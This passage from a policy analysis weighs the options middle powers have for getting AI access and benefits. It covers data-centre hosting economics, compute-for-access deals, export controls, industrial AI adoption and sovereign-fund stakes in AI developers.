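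Cheap electricity gets more attention than it deserves. Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026) reported that Nscale pays 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour at Narvik, against a European average of 10. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it would pay about $57 million a year less at Narvik than at the average European price. But Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a new data centre of that size, full of current chips, earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's saving equals about nine days of revenue.

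The difference comes from chips. Together with other computing equipment, they make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, by Bank of America's estimate, and this equipment costs about the same everywhere. One investment firm calculates that its yearly depreciation is about seven times the electricity bill. Electricity costs matter more as the chips age, because their rent falls, possibly to tens of millions of dollars a month for the whole site.

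### Carnegie's comparison of ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a location attractive. It covers twelve years of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries, including construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue. It discounts future cash flows at about 6 per cent a year. The model assumes that a chip earns the same rent in every country and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which the owner starts with gas turbines. The result for an American site is roughly $10 billion.

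| Change to the American data centre | Value lost |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The usual state tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Buyers bear 60 per cent of a 20 per cent tariff on servers | $172 million |
| The climate is hot instead of cool | $60 million |

The paper concludes that speed matters most, and countries that build faster generally rank higher. The United Arab Emirates comes first, with 22 months from project approval to the first running chips and a value 3.5 per cent above the American one. The United States is second with 24 months, ahead of Finland, Canada and India. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany, which comes last, 42. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

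The claim that speed matters is more reliable than the ranking of countries. The paper reports only moderate to low confidence in its timelines outside the United States, and the one for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by a single company. The assumption that chips earn the same rent in every country is a bigger problem. By the paper's figures, 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 per cent, so a country where chips earned just 2 per cent more would cancel out the Emirates' lead. In the paper's check of cloud prices for an older generation of chips, most countries were within 10 per cent of one another, and South Korea was 23 per cent higher. The baseline also leaves out the war in the Gulf.

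The small gaps between countries limit how much a host can demand. If a company can build in Texas instead, the Emirates can't demand concessions worth more than their 3.5 per cent advantage, about $350 million for a site of this size. Some governments are paying to attract data centres, which leaves them in a poor position to demand anything. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday that could be worth over half a billion dollars to one such site. Britain offers faster planning approval and grid connections in "AI Growth Zones", along with cheaper electricity, so at least some of its effort goes towards what companies need most.

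### Trading compute for access

In a compute-for-access deal, a country hosts data centres for an AI company in exchange for guaranteed access to the company's best models. Anton Leicht, whose case for a joint frontier model appears above, considers this the best general way for middle powers to secure access. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a country able to build about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get "access parity", meaning any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country.

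In normal times, a company gives up very little by promising a host country equal access to its models, because it wants foreign customers anyway. The host needs the promise in case the US government objects, but the company may then be unable to keep it. For example, a contract with Britain or Japan would not allow Anthropic to ignore a US export order.

Leicht answers that the company would lobby for the host. If Anthropic and Nvidia had contracts and working data centres in a country, they would have a strong reason to ask officials in Washington to exempt it. He prefers deals with companies to agreements with the US government, because the government can reopen an agreement over an unrelated issue. For example, Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in 2025, and that December the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks.

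Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, doubted that lobbying would matter much if officials were alarmed. He cited reports that SK Telecom's access to Mythos had helped prompt the June order. Leicht replied that the loss of Fable didn't break parity, since Americans had lost it too. That is correct under the wording of a parity promise, but a host that had built a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic would still have lost the model. Later that month, the government restored Mythos to American organisations first, and a promise limited to models on general sale would not have helped the host. Leicht accepts that restricted models are different. He thinks a host would have to meet American security standards to get them, including on ties to China, and that its data centres would matter less.

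So the deal mainly protects a host against being left out of ordinary commercial releases. This is worth having, particularly if the frontier premium is large and officials have no strong feelings about the country. It would be worth more if the contract also reserved computing capacity for local customers, because when capacity is short, a model can be on sale in a country but unavailable to most people who want it.

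The host can also threaten to turn the machines off. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors compare hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit share of world computing power would matter if a country could credibly take it offline. A developer that ran a tenth of its computing in one country would lose that tenth at once, and some of its customers would notice within the hour. But if its capacity grew as fast as the world's, by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would replace the loss in about a month. Replacing a loss of 30 per cent would take between three and four months.

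The comparison with oil also overstates the hosts' leverage. An oil exporter that stops pumping can sell the oil later, whereas a host that stops a data centre loses rent and tax on machines that belong to someone else and lose value every month they stand idle. Norway could at least sell some of the electricity to other customers, though weak transmission lines limit how much it can send south. A host's leverage is greatest just after expensive new chips arrive. Four years later, when the owner has to decide whether to replace them, it can move elsewhere quite cheaply.

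### What the Emirates, Norway and Britain got

OpenAI announced large projects in all three countries in 2025, under the name Stargate.

| | Emirates | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 gigawatt, in a 5-gigawatt campus | 230 megawatts, later 520 | Chips rented from Nscale |
| Progress | First 200 megawatts nearly finished | 100 megawatts under construction, due in 2027 | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |
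| Main American user | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google, reportedly, at Nscale's London site |
| Known guarantee of equal access | None | None | None |

The Emirates are the furthest ahead. G42, an Abu Dhabi company controlled by the country's national security adviser, pays for the Stargate UAE data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it (The Decoder, *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*). The US government agreed to let the country import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, and the Emirates agreed to help build equivalent infrastructure in the United States. After the end of 2025, a contractor reported that the structures for the first 200 megawatts were standing (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). *New update on Stargate UAE* (Varghese) reports that G42 expected to complete the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but had no confirmed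 dates for the rest of the site's planned gigawatt or for the wider campus.

Leicht thinks the Emirates couldn't ask for guaranteed access because getting the chips at all was already controversial in Washington. The Emirates have kept negotiating since. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four more agreements with organisations in Abu Dhabi, on energy, government, investment and the use of AI. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, told the Emirati state news agency WAM about staff training and AI tools for government and industry (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). He didn't mention a right to new models on the same terms as Americans. Gulf funds were also discussing an investment in OpenAI (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026), which may earn more goodwill than the data centres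 do.

In Norway, the original plan was for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI never closed a deal with Nscale, and Microsoft took the capacity instead, on top of an earlier contract worth $6.2 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*). In September 2026 the builder Hent signed contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, due for completion in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Nscale still depends heavily on the plans of one customer, Microsoft, which in November turned down an option to more than double one of its data centre contracts with the company (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*).

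OpenAI blamed British energy prices and regulation when it paused Stargate UK. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States, so price matters more in the British case than in most of Carnegie's comparisons.

Both European sites had another American tenant within weeks, which suggests that companies badly want capacity that is nearly ready. But a promise of access from OpenAI would have been worthless to Norway once Microsoft became the tenant. A government that wants such a promise would do better to attach it to the grid connection or the planning permission, so that whoever uses the site has to accept it.

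None of the three has come close to building the gigawatt in one to two years that Leicht has in mind. If the Emirates finish their first phase by the end of 2026, they will have built a fifth of a gigawatt in about 19 months, with a government that can order state-owned utilities to put AI first. Few countries could attempt a gigawatt site more than once or twice. Norway has about a gigawatt of surplus power, so one such site would use all of it. At full capacity, the Emirati campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now (Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

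### Computers that governments own

A government can get more control by owning the machines. In a national computing centre, the land, the chips and the operator are all subject to domestic law, so the US government can't order the staff to cut off a hospital. These centres can run open-weight models for public services, train specialised models and give researchers computing time they couldn't otherwise afford. They can't run GPT-6 or Claude unless the developer agrees to install it, because neither model's parameters are public.

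They can also train fairly large models, slowly. Suppose each of the 24,000 processors in Germany's Jupiter can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that during training. Jupiter would then need about four months, with no other users, to reach the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier model. A leading American developer can train a model of that size much faster and still have chips left for experiments and customers. As of June 2026, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

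The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Together they would hold as many chips as the Emirates may import in a single year. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, but a year later nobody had started building. Private European companies have moved faster. Mistral, for example, invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026.

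Owning a cluster doesn't end dependence on foreign suppliers. Jupiter uses Nvidia chips, and any new European cluster competitive with American ones would almost certainly need American-designed chips too. An owner could lose access both to new chips and to Nvidia's updates to the software that its existing chips need.

A host with little public compute could combine the two approaches by asking for part of the site as well as a promise. A tenth of a one-gigawatt data centre is 100 megawatts, enough to power nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, twice the number of processors in Jupiter. If the government owned those chips, it could run an open-weight model on them the day it lost access to the American models. The company would then have less reason to break its promise, and the country would suffer less if the US government forced the company to break it.

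### Export licences

Almost every plan to host advanced AI chips needs the US government to at least accept it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, with limits that depended on their security ties with the United States. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security thinks the rule still clearly showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute (Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*).

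No single worldwide rule replaced it. The administration negotiated with governments one at a time, starting with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. It also added licence requirements for some countries, such as the November 2026 rules for Malaysia and four others, which favour American-owned data centres. With a published cap, governments would at least have known how many chips they could count on. Now a government with something to offer Washington can get far more chips than a cap would have allowed, but it also has to keep Washington satisfied. Owners replace their chips every few years, so a host has to stay on good terms with Washington for as long as it wants a modern data centre.

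### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian forces struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran also threatened the Stargate site, but an executive at a state-owned AI company said work there "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The strikes did raise the cost of building in the Gulf. By one estimate, insurance against war damage became nineteen times as expensive, at $5 million per $100 million of cover.

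Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modelled two versions of the war. In the first, a six-month delay, somewhat more expensive construction and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital cost put the Emirates 1.7 per cent behind the United States. In the second, a one-year delay and a 1 per cent premium put them 7.8 per cent behind, in sixth place. Both premiums are far below the reported 5 per cent, so the Emirates could fall further behind, although an owner might insure only part of a site.

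The danger also weakens the host in negotiations. The Emirates rely on American help to defend themselves, and a government that wants American air defences around its data centres is unlikely to threaten to switch the data centres off. A company worried about missiles might prefer Finland or Canada, which seem much safer, even if construction there took a year longer.

### Whether hosting strengthens the leader

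Egan wants the United States to keep the most capable computing infrastructure under its own control and to supply partners with "subfrontier" amounts. She argues that this would extend American influence and crowd out China. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors want allies to have a larger share, but they too recommend building abroad partly because it would let the United States get around its shortages of electricity and public support. Critics of hosting could cite either paper. If American companies own or rent most of the new machines, data centres in Norway and Abu Dhabi give more computing power to the United States, which already has the most.

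A host country's leverage tends to rise with its contribution to American power, because both depend on what the companies would do otherwise. If Microsoft could build just as quickly in Wyoming, its Norwegian data centre adds almost nothing to American power, but Norway also has almost no leverage, because Microsoft can leave. If Microsoft has run out of electricity at home, Norway can ask for a great deal, but only because it is supplying computing power that Microsoft couldn't get elsewhere. The Emirates do more than Norway to strengthen the United States, since they also agreed to help pay for infrastructure there.

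Hosting could still make dominance less likely if the host uses its position to get its own chips, or to make the company it hosts reserve capacity for customers outside the United States. Ownership by a company like Nscale helps a little, because the chips remain European-owned when an American tenant leaves. But during the lease, a tenant such as Microsoft decides what runs on them.

Data centres abroad might be more useful against a small group that seized power in Washington. The group could send police to a data centre in Texas, but it would need the local authorities' cooperation to take over one in Norway or Finland. If it forced Microsoft to run its systems from Narvik, Norway could cut the power. But most AI compute is in the United States, and the group would keep all of it.

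## Using AI in industry

Forethought's hopeful argument for middle powers is that AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, manual labour, expert know-how, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an AI system can design a better robot, but somebody still has to build it. If AI companies keep only a small part of the gain from their models, much of the rest should go to people in other countries, even if every frontier model is American.

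The list should also include test facilities. Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that developers who promise cures for cancer will still need someone to test the drugs and build the factories that make them.

### How the gain divides

Let a be the part of the gain that AI companies keep, and b the part of the complementary inputs that lies outside the United States. If the rest of the gain goes to the owners of those inputs in proportion to what they own, owners abroad receive

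b(1 − a)

of the total. With b at 0.7 and a at 0.2, they receive 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 56 per cent. If a rises to 0.7, they receive only 21 per cent. With a at 0.2, b would have to fall to about 0.26 to do the same damage.

The formula separates how much AI companies can charge from where the useful factories are, but it simplifies a great deal. It treats a machine in Stuttgart and one in Shenzhen as interchangeable, leaves out the possibility that an American owns either, and assigns none of the gain to customers, who often get much of it through lower prices.

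### What AI companies can keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much innovators in general keep. In his model, an invention lowers the cost of a product from C₀ to C₁, and the inventor charges

P = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

where α is the part of the saving that the inventor keeps at first. If the cost falls from 100 to 80 and α is 0.07, the price is 81.40, so buyers get 18.60 of the 20 saved. The inventor's part then shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the invention or improve on it. Using American data for 1948 to 2001, and assuming that the inventor's part shrinks by 20 per cent a year, Nordhaus put α at between 5 and 10 per cent. Over the whole life of an invention, innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the gain, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*.

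If AI followed this pattern, owners abroad would receive nearly all of b. But Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment. A German manufacturer's bill for AI also covers the developer's chips, electricity, salaries and ordinary profits, and most of that money leaves Germany. Nordhaus's figure is also an average, and industries differ widely. He notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, and farmers very little. He warns that his method doesn't properly measure gains that cross borders.

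Faster progress would favour the innovators. In the model, when productivity grows at a steady rate h and the inventor's share shrinks at a rate λ, the profit margin is αh / (λ − h). With α at 0.07 and λ at 0.2, the margin is 0.8 per cent if productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and 21 per cent if it grows by 15 per cent, because much more of the technology in use is then too new for anyone to have copied. If copying also sped up, as Davidson expects, the margin would fall again.

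Nordhaus's result isn't entirely good news for factory owners either, because most of the gain went to consumers. Competition can push down a robot maker's prices just as it does an AI company's. If every German robot maker adopts the same AI, their customers get cheaper robots, and many of those customers are American. A manufacturer keeps a large part of the gain only if it has something that competitors can't easily match.

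More recent evidence also suggests that a is low for now. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that AI companies can't lock in their customers, because switching models is often just a change of settings, and that cheap open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. They compare the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which costs $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. Anthropic told investors in May 2026 to expect its first operating profit, about $559 million on quarterly revenue of $10.9 billion, a margin of 5 per cent. The company reportedly expected to make losses again later in the year.

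Developers also find it hard to stop spending and collect profits, because rivals would catch up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare them to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner earnings on staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

The price gap also supports the opposite conclusion, since people who pay 22 times as much for a model must think it is worth it. The frontier premium limits the price, just as it limits what a government can extract by threatening to cut off access. If a factory could get 80 per cent of the gain with an open-weight model, after paying to run it, the frontier developer's share of the gain, *a*, can't exceed 0.2. If it could get only 30 per cent, *a* could reach 0.7. Competition among frontier developers can keep the price below these limits, but a single developer far ahead of the rest could charge close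 to the maximum.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the gain from AI to go to chipmakers and to organisations that learn to use it well. Their example of such an organisation is a tax authority that wants to catch fraud. Existing models can already flag suspicious returns, but officials must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, so a better model would help only a little. Their argument is plausible for most office work today. It is less convincing for AI that could reorganise a factory or do an engineer's research, and they accept that self-improving AI might be an exception.

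### Where the factories and robots are

Countries outside the United States produce about three quarters of world output, including roughly a fifth from China. By this broad measure, b is 0.75, of which countries other than China have 0.55. Industrial robots are a better guide to where AI could direct machines, and their distribution is very different. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives these figures for 2025, with shares calculated from a world total of about 600,000.

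| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world total | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | 6% | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | 4% | −8% |
| All others | about 117,000 | about 20% | not given |

On this measure b is 0.94, of which China accounts for 0.59 and all other countries outside the United States for 0.35. If AI companies kept a fifth of the gain, China would receive 47 per cent and the other countries 28 per cent. If AI companies kept 70 per cent, the other countries would receive about 10 per cent. The spread of industrial AI could therefore prevent the United States from dominating alone, but it would also make China, the other frontier country, much stronger.

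A count of robots is a crude measure of value, because a robot in a toy factory counts as much as one that machines turbine blades. It also doesn't show who made the robots. Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 robots in China in 2025, nearly a third of the world's new robots, and foreign suppliers sold the other 45 per cent of those installed there. That is a large market for foreign suppliers, though China's government would like its own companies to supply those robots instead.

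Japan, South Korea and Germany use robots intensively. South Korea has 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, Germany 449 and Japan 446, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations fell in all three countries in 2025, and by 11 per cent in the European Union as a whole. Some of the decline may be temporary. The federation expects South Korean carmakers' new investments to take effect in 2027 and 2028, but it sees no major recovery in Japan soon.

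European companies have also been slow to make much use of AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 per cent did not use AI at all, 33 per cent used it infrequently, 31 per cent moderately and 7 per cent significantly. Firms most often blamed a lack of skills. A country doesn't need its own frontier models to do better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites Microsoft estimates that rank countries by how widely people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore near the top and the United States 24th.

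### The case for adoption and physical AI

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can't win the race to build frontier AI but can compete, and even lead, in adapting it to their governments and economies, though not easily. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation raises the questions of how middle powers can guarantee their access to imported AI and which bottlenecks they can occupy. It also raises the risk that income will move from workers to owners of capital, and from other economies to the countries that build AI. The formula represents the second shift as a rise in *a*.

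Leicht's favourite example is a highly automated factory that works closely with an American model. The model suggests a better way to make a component, the factory tries it, and sensors measure the result so that the model can suggest another change. He thinks such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the model. Its owner could keep a large part of the gain while few other factories could do the same.

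Brookings also sees physical and industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, because American companies have a weaker hold there than in general-purpose software. It thinks competing with China on price or volume would fail, so it recommends concentrating on hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and defence, where a buyer may reject a Chinese control system however cheap it is. Governments could provide the demand. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 per cent of that to trusted industrial AI would create a market of €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories.

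Japan has made a start with Noetra, a project to build AI models for robots and other machines. Investors include 44 companies and organisations, and Honda, Sony and SoftBank are among the participants. Noetra plans to have a robotics model around the 2030 financial year, which may be too late if AI progresses quickly. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still interfere with its supply.

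The strategy depends on companies changing how they work. Leicht wants more flexible labour markets, so people can move quickly into jobs that AI does badly, and compensation for those who lose out. If governments protect every existing job, he expects firms to become uncompetitive and then lay off far more people at once. His argument is reasonable for a country whose competitors adopt AI faster, but a government that made dismissals easier just before a wave of automation would need to compensate workers very well to win the next election.

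### If AI companies buy the factories

A country can't keep much of the gain from its factories if Americans own them. Leicht says Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's new company, plans to buy industrial capacity and redeploy it as AI improves. A family that thinks its firm is worth a few hundred million might happily accept a few billion, although the firm could be worth far more once AI depends on what it makes.

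After such a sale, b stays the same if we measure it by location and falls if we measure it by ownership. Germany would still collect taxes, its workers would earn wages, and its courts would have authority over the site, but the buyer would receive the profits and could move the machines or designs elsewhere.

Leicht wants governments to screen foreign investment in these firms, and Chatham House recommends giving reviewers the power to block purchases of strategic AI assets. Screening could work, but officials would have to identify the important firms before it was obvious which ones mattered. Blocking a sale can leave a factory with an owner who has no money to modernise it. It might be better to let the buyer take a minority stake, on condition that production and research stay in the country. Some sales would do no financial harm if the price reflected what the firm will be worth, because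 the sellers would get much of the gain in advance, but their country would still lose whatever leverage the firm gave it.

### If production moves to the United States

The American government and American companies could also build new factories at home. Reed, who interviewed Leicht, accepts that the United States would keep more leverage than its partners and would have a reason to re-industrialise and cut them out. That reason becomes stronger as a foreign bottleneck becomes more profitable.

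Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 91,000 robots in 2025, 2.4 times as many as the United States. If American installations kept growing by 12 per cent a year, they would take nearly eight years to reach that level. At 50 per cent, they would take just over two. New factories also need suppliers and experienced staff, as TSMC found in Arizona. Foreign manufacturers therefore have time before the United States catches up if growth is slow, but perhaps very little if AI speeds up construction itself.

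Leicht proposes making existing factories so easy for AI developers to work with that rebuilding them in America isn't worth the trouble. This would require production lines that engineers can rearrange quickly, sensors throughout the plant, skilled staff, and rules that let the data reach American developers. He also doubts that American companies would want to replace every foreign industry, since they could use their chips and engineers more profitably elsewhere. This comparative advantage would protect ordinary industries better than it would protect the bottlenecks, which a government might rebuild for security reasons even at a loss.

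### If robots make existing skills worthless

If a factory sends detailed data to an American developer, the developer's model may learn what the factory's engineers know. After learning from a hundred plants, the model might be able to run a new one in Texas with inexperienced staff. Following Leicht's advice to share data could then destroy the advantage that the advice is meant to protect.

Contracts offer some defence. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that corporate agreements usually stop AI companies from training on customers' data, and they expect manufacturers of machine tools to keep control of their data. Brookings favours federated training, in which each plant improves a shared model without sending out its raw data. The shared model still learns from that data, so it matters a great deal who owns the model. Noetra makes sense more because it would give Japanese manufacturers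 a stake in a model that learns their methods than because it might beat American models in general.

Some inputs would keep their value even if robots became as skilled as the best machinists. A drug company would still need patients for its trials and regulators to approve the results, and a chemical plant would still need a suitable site and a permit. Smarter machines don't make these much easier to obtain. A country whose main asset is its workers' experience is more at risk of losing its advantage, particularly if other countries can buy the same robots.

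### If heavy use deepens dependence

Forethought hopes that heavy use of AI will protect middle powers, because an AI company loses more money by cutting off a larger customer. But a larger customer also loses more. If AI companies keep a share *a* of the gain and users keep the rest, a cut-off costs users (1 − *a*)/*a* times as much as it costs the companies. If *a* is 0.2, users lose four dollars for every dollar the companies lose. Using ten times as much AI makes both losses ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same. Low prices make adoption attractive, but they also reduce *a*, which makes users' losses larger relative to the companies' losses.

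The companies could lose even less, since a company short of chips can sell the freed capacity to someone else. The decision may also not be theirs, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Leicht grants that cutting a country off would hurt the United States much less than retaliating would hurt that country, even if the country made very sophisticated machinery.

Users lose less from being cut off if they have a good fallback. If a is still 0.2, users who could keep three quarters of their gain by switching to an open-weight model would lose only as much as the companies. Competition among American developers keeps prices low, but it can't replace such a fallback because the US government could cut users off from all of these developers at once.

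Brookings expects fallbacks to get worse as foreign systems move from offices into factories, because data will accumulate in proprietary systems, workers will learn one company's tools, and governments will hesitate to disturb services that people rely on. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say switching is easy, but they are mostly describing software that sends a question to a model and receives an answer. A manufacturer that changes the model controlling a welding line would have to test the whole line again.

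Leicht's *import imperatives* recommends redundant supply, with weaker models under domestic control and contracts with several foreign suppliers for the best ones. Companies left alone will probably buy too little backup supply, because maintaining a second system is expensive and much of the harm from a national cut-off would fall on other people. A government could require backup supply wherever a stoppage would affect the public, starting with hospitals and the electricity grid.

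Adopting American AI could still give a country leverage if its factories supplied something that American companies needed. Suppose American robot makers bought most of their precision gears from German plants that ran on American AI. Cutting off the plants' access to that AI would then stop robot production in the United States as well. But the leverage would come from supplying the gears, and Germany could have it without using American AI.

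### Telling the outcomes apart

Prices will probably be the earliest sign that AI companies are keeping more of the gains from AI. Frontier models would become more expensive relative to open-weight ones, customers would keep paying for them, and the developers would stay profitable even after covering the cost of training the next model. A single profitable quarter is weak evidence that AI companies are keeping more of the gains.

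Company records would show whether AI developers and their investors were buying up makers of robots and machine tools. It would take longer to confirm that production was moving to America, because American installations would have to grow for several years while those in Japan, South Korea and Germany fell, and American factories would have to take over the same products. The 2025 figures fit that pattern, but a bad year for carmakers could also explain them. Comparing how long new plants take to reach normal output could show whether know-how has lost its value. If an American plant with inexperienced staff caught up with an established German one in months, the German engineers' skills would be worth much less than they are now.

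Governments can measure their dependence by running a few factories on the fallback for a week and recording how much output they lose. It is harder to know in advance whether heavy use gives a country any leverage. The best evidence would be the United States exempting German or Japanese factories from its next cut-off because stopping them would hurt American production. US officials granted no such exemption in June 2026.

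## Investing in AI companies

A country that pays American AI companies for their models can get some of the money back by owning part of those companies. Several governments have bought shares through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, often from oil. Forethought suggests that middle powers invest "billions or trillions" in leading developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. So far the funds appear to have gained very little beyond a claim on profits.

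### Which governments own what

The United Arab Emirates has invested more in frontier developers than any other Gulf state. It invests mainly through MGX, a firm that the AI company G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala set up in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs MGX. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN has invested in xAI.

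The funds rarely publish the size of these stakes. Anthropic listed its shares in New York in November 2026, but its prospectus names only Amazon and Google as large shareholders. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that investors who held less than 5 per cent and weren't selling shares could stay anonymous.

Some of these stakes can still be estimated. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX told Bloomberg its Anthropic shares had gained about $20 billion by the end of the first day of trading. Anthropic was then worth $1.8 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, so MGX must own more than 1.1 per cent. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion since 2025. That would have bought 2.5 per cent of Anthropic at its September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, but under 0.5 per cent at its May 2026 valuation of $965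 billion.

| Investor | Company | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Emirates) | Anthropic | 1 to 5% |
| MGX (Emirates) | OpenAI, xAI | Unknown |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic, xAI | Unknown |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| Norway's oil fund | Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon | 1 to 1.5% each |
| Mubadala (Emirates) | GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker | 80% |
| Taiwan's National Development Fund | TSMC | 6% |

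Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and its rules keep it below 10 per cent of the votes in any company. It mostly buys shares in listed companies, so it missed the early growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Temasek, one of Singapore's two large state investors, backs a partnership that joined MGX in buying the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion.

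GlobalFoundries is the only American company in the table controlled by a foreign state, the United Arab Emirates. In 2018 it stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, so owning it gives the Emirates no leverage over AI developers.

### What $30 billion buys

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026), MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock were in talks to provide the money. If the valuation includes the new investment, $30 billion would buy about 2.1 per cent of the company.

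An investor who adds x to a company worth V before the investment owns x / (V + x) of it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a more recent target valuation for OpenAI of $1.25 trillion before new investment, which would make the stake 2.3 per cent. At that valuation, a tenth of the company would cost $139 billion, and the $500 billion that Leicht estimates a jointly built frontier model would cost would buy 29 per cent.

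A stake also shrinks when the company issues more shares. An investor that owned 2 per cent of Anthropic after its February 2026 funding round would have had about 1.7 per cent by the end of November, unless it bought more in the May round or at the listing.

Anthropic's shares were far cheaper a few years ago. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 that they could convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so the same sum would have bought 16 to 40 times as many shares at the earlier prices. A middle power could have afforded a large stake in 2023, though few governments would have risked billions on a company with hardly any revenue.

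### Profits, information and access

The clearest benefit of a stake is protection against rising prices. Suppose a country accounts for 3 per cent of a developer's sales and its sovereign fund owns 3 per cent of the shares. If the developer raises its prices everywhere and earns an extra $100 million, the country pays $3 million more as a customer and gains $3 million as an owner. A stake would therefore help if AI companies began to keep more of the gain from AI. But this protection would be expensive. Three per cent of Anthropic cost $45 billion at the listing price, and the country would need similar stakes in the other developers it buys from.

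Owning shares in an AI developer wouldn't protect a country that lost access to the developer's models. Dividends can't replace the AI that a hospital's software depends on, and the shares would probably fall at the same time because the developer would be losing foreign customers.

Investors in private companies often see financial results that outsiders don't, but once a company lists its shares, everyone can see the same accounts. A government worried about dominance would rather know what a company's next model can do and who is allowed to use it, and shareholders have no general right to that information.

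A government needs a contract to secure access, and buying shares on a stock exchange doesn't give it one. The money goes to another shareholder, so the developer has no reason to promise anything in return. A government would do better to buy new shares directly from the company, when it can ask for terms, than to invest once the company is listed, as Forethought suggests. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares this way alongside its listing. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the buyers were seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and TSMC, all of which help supply its computing power.

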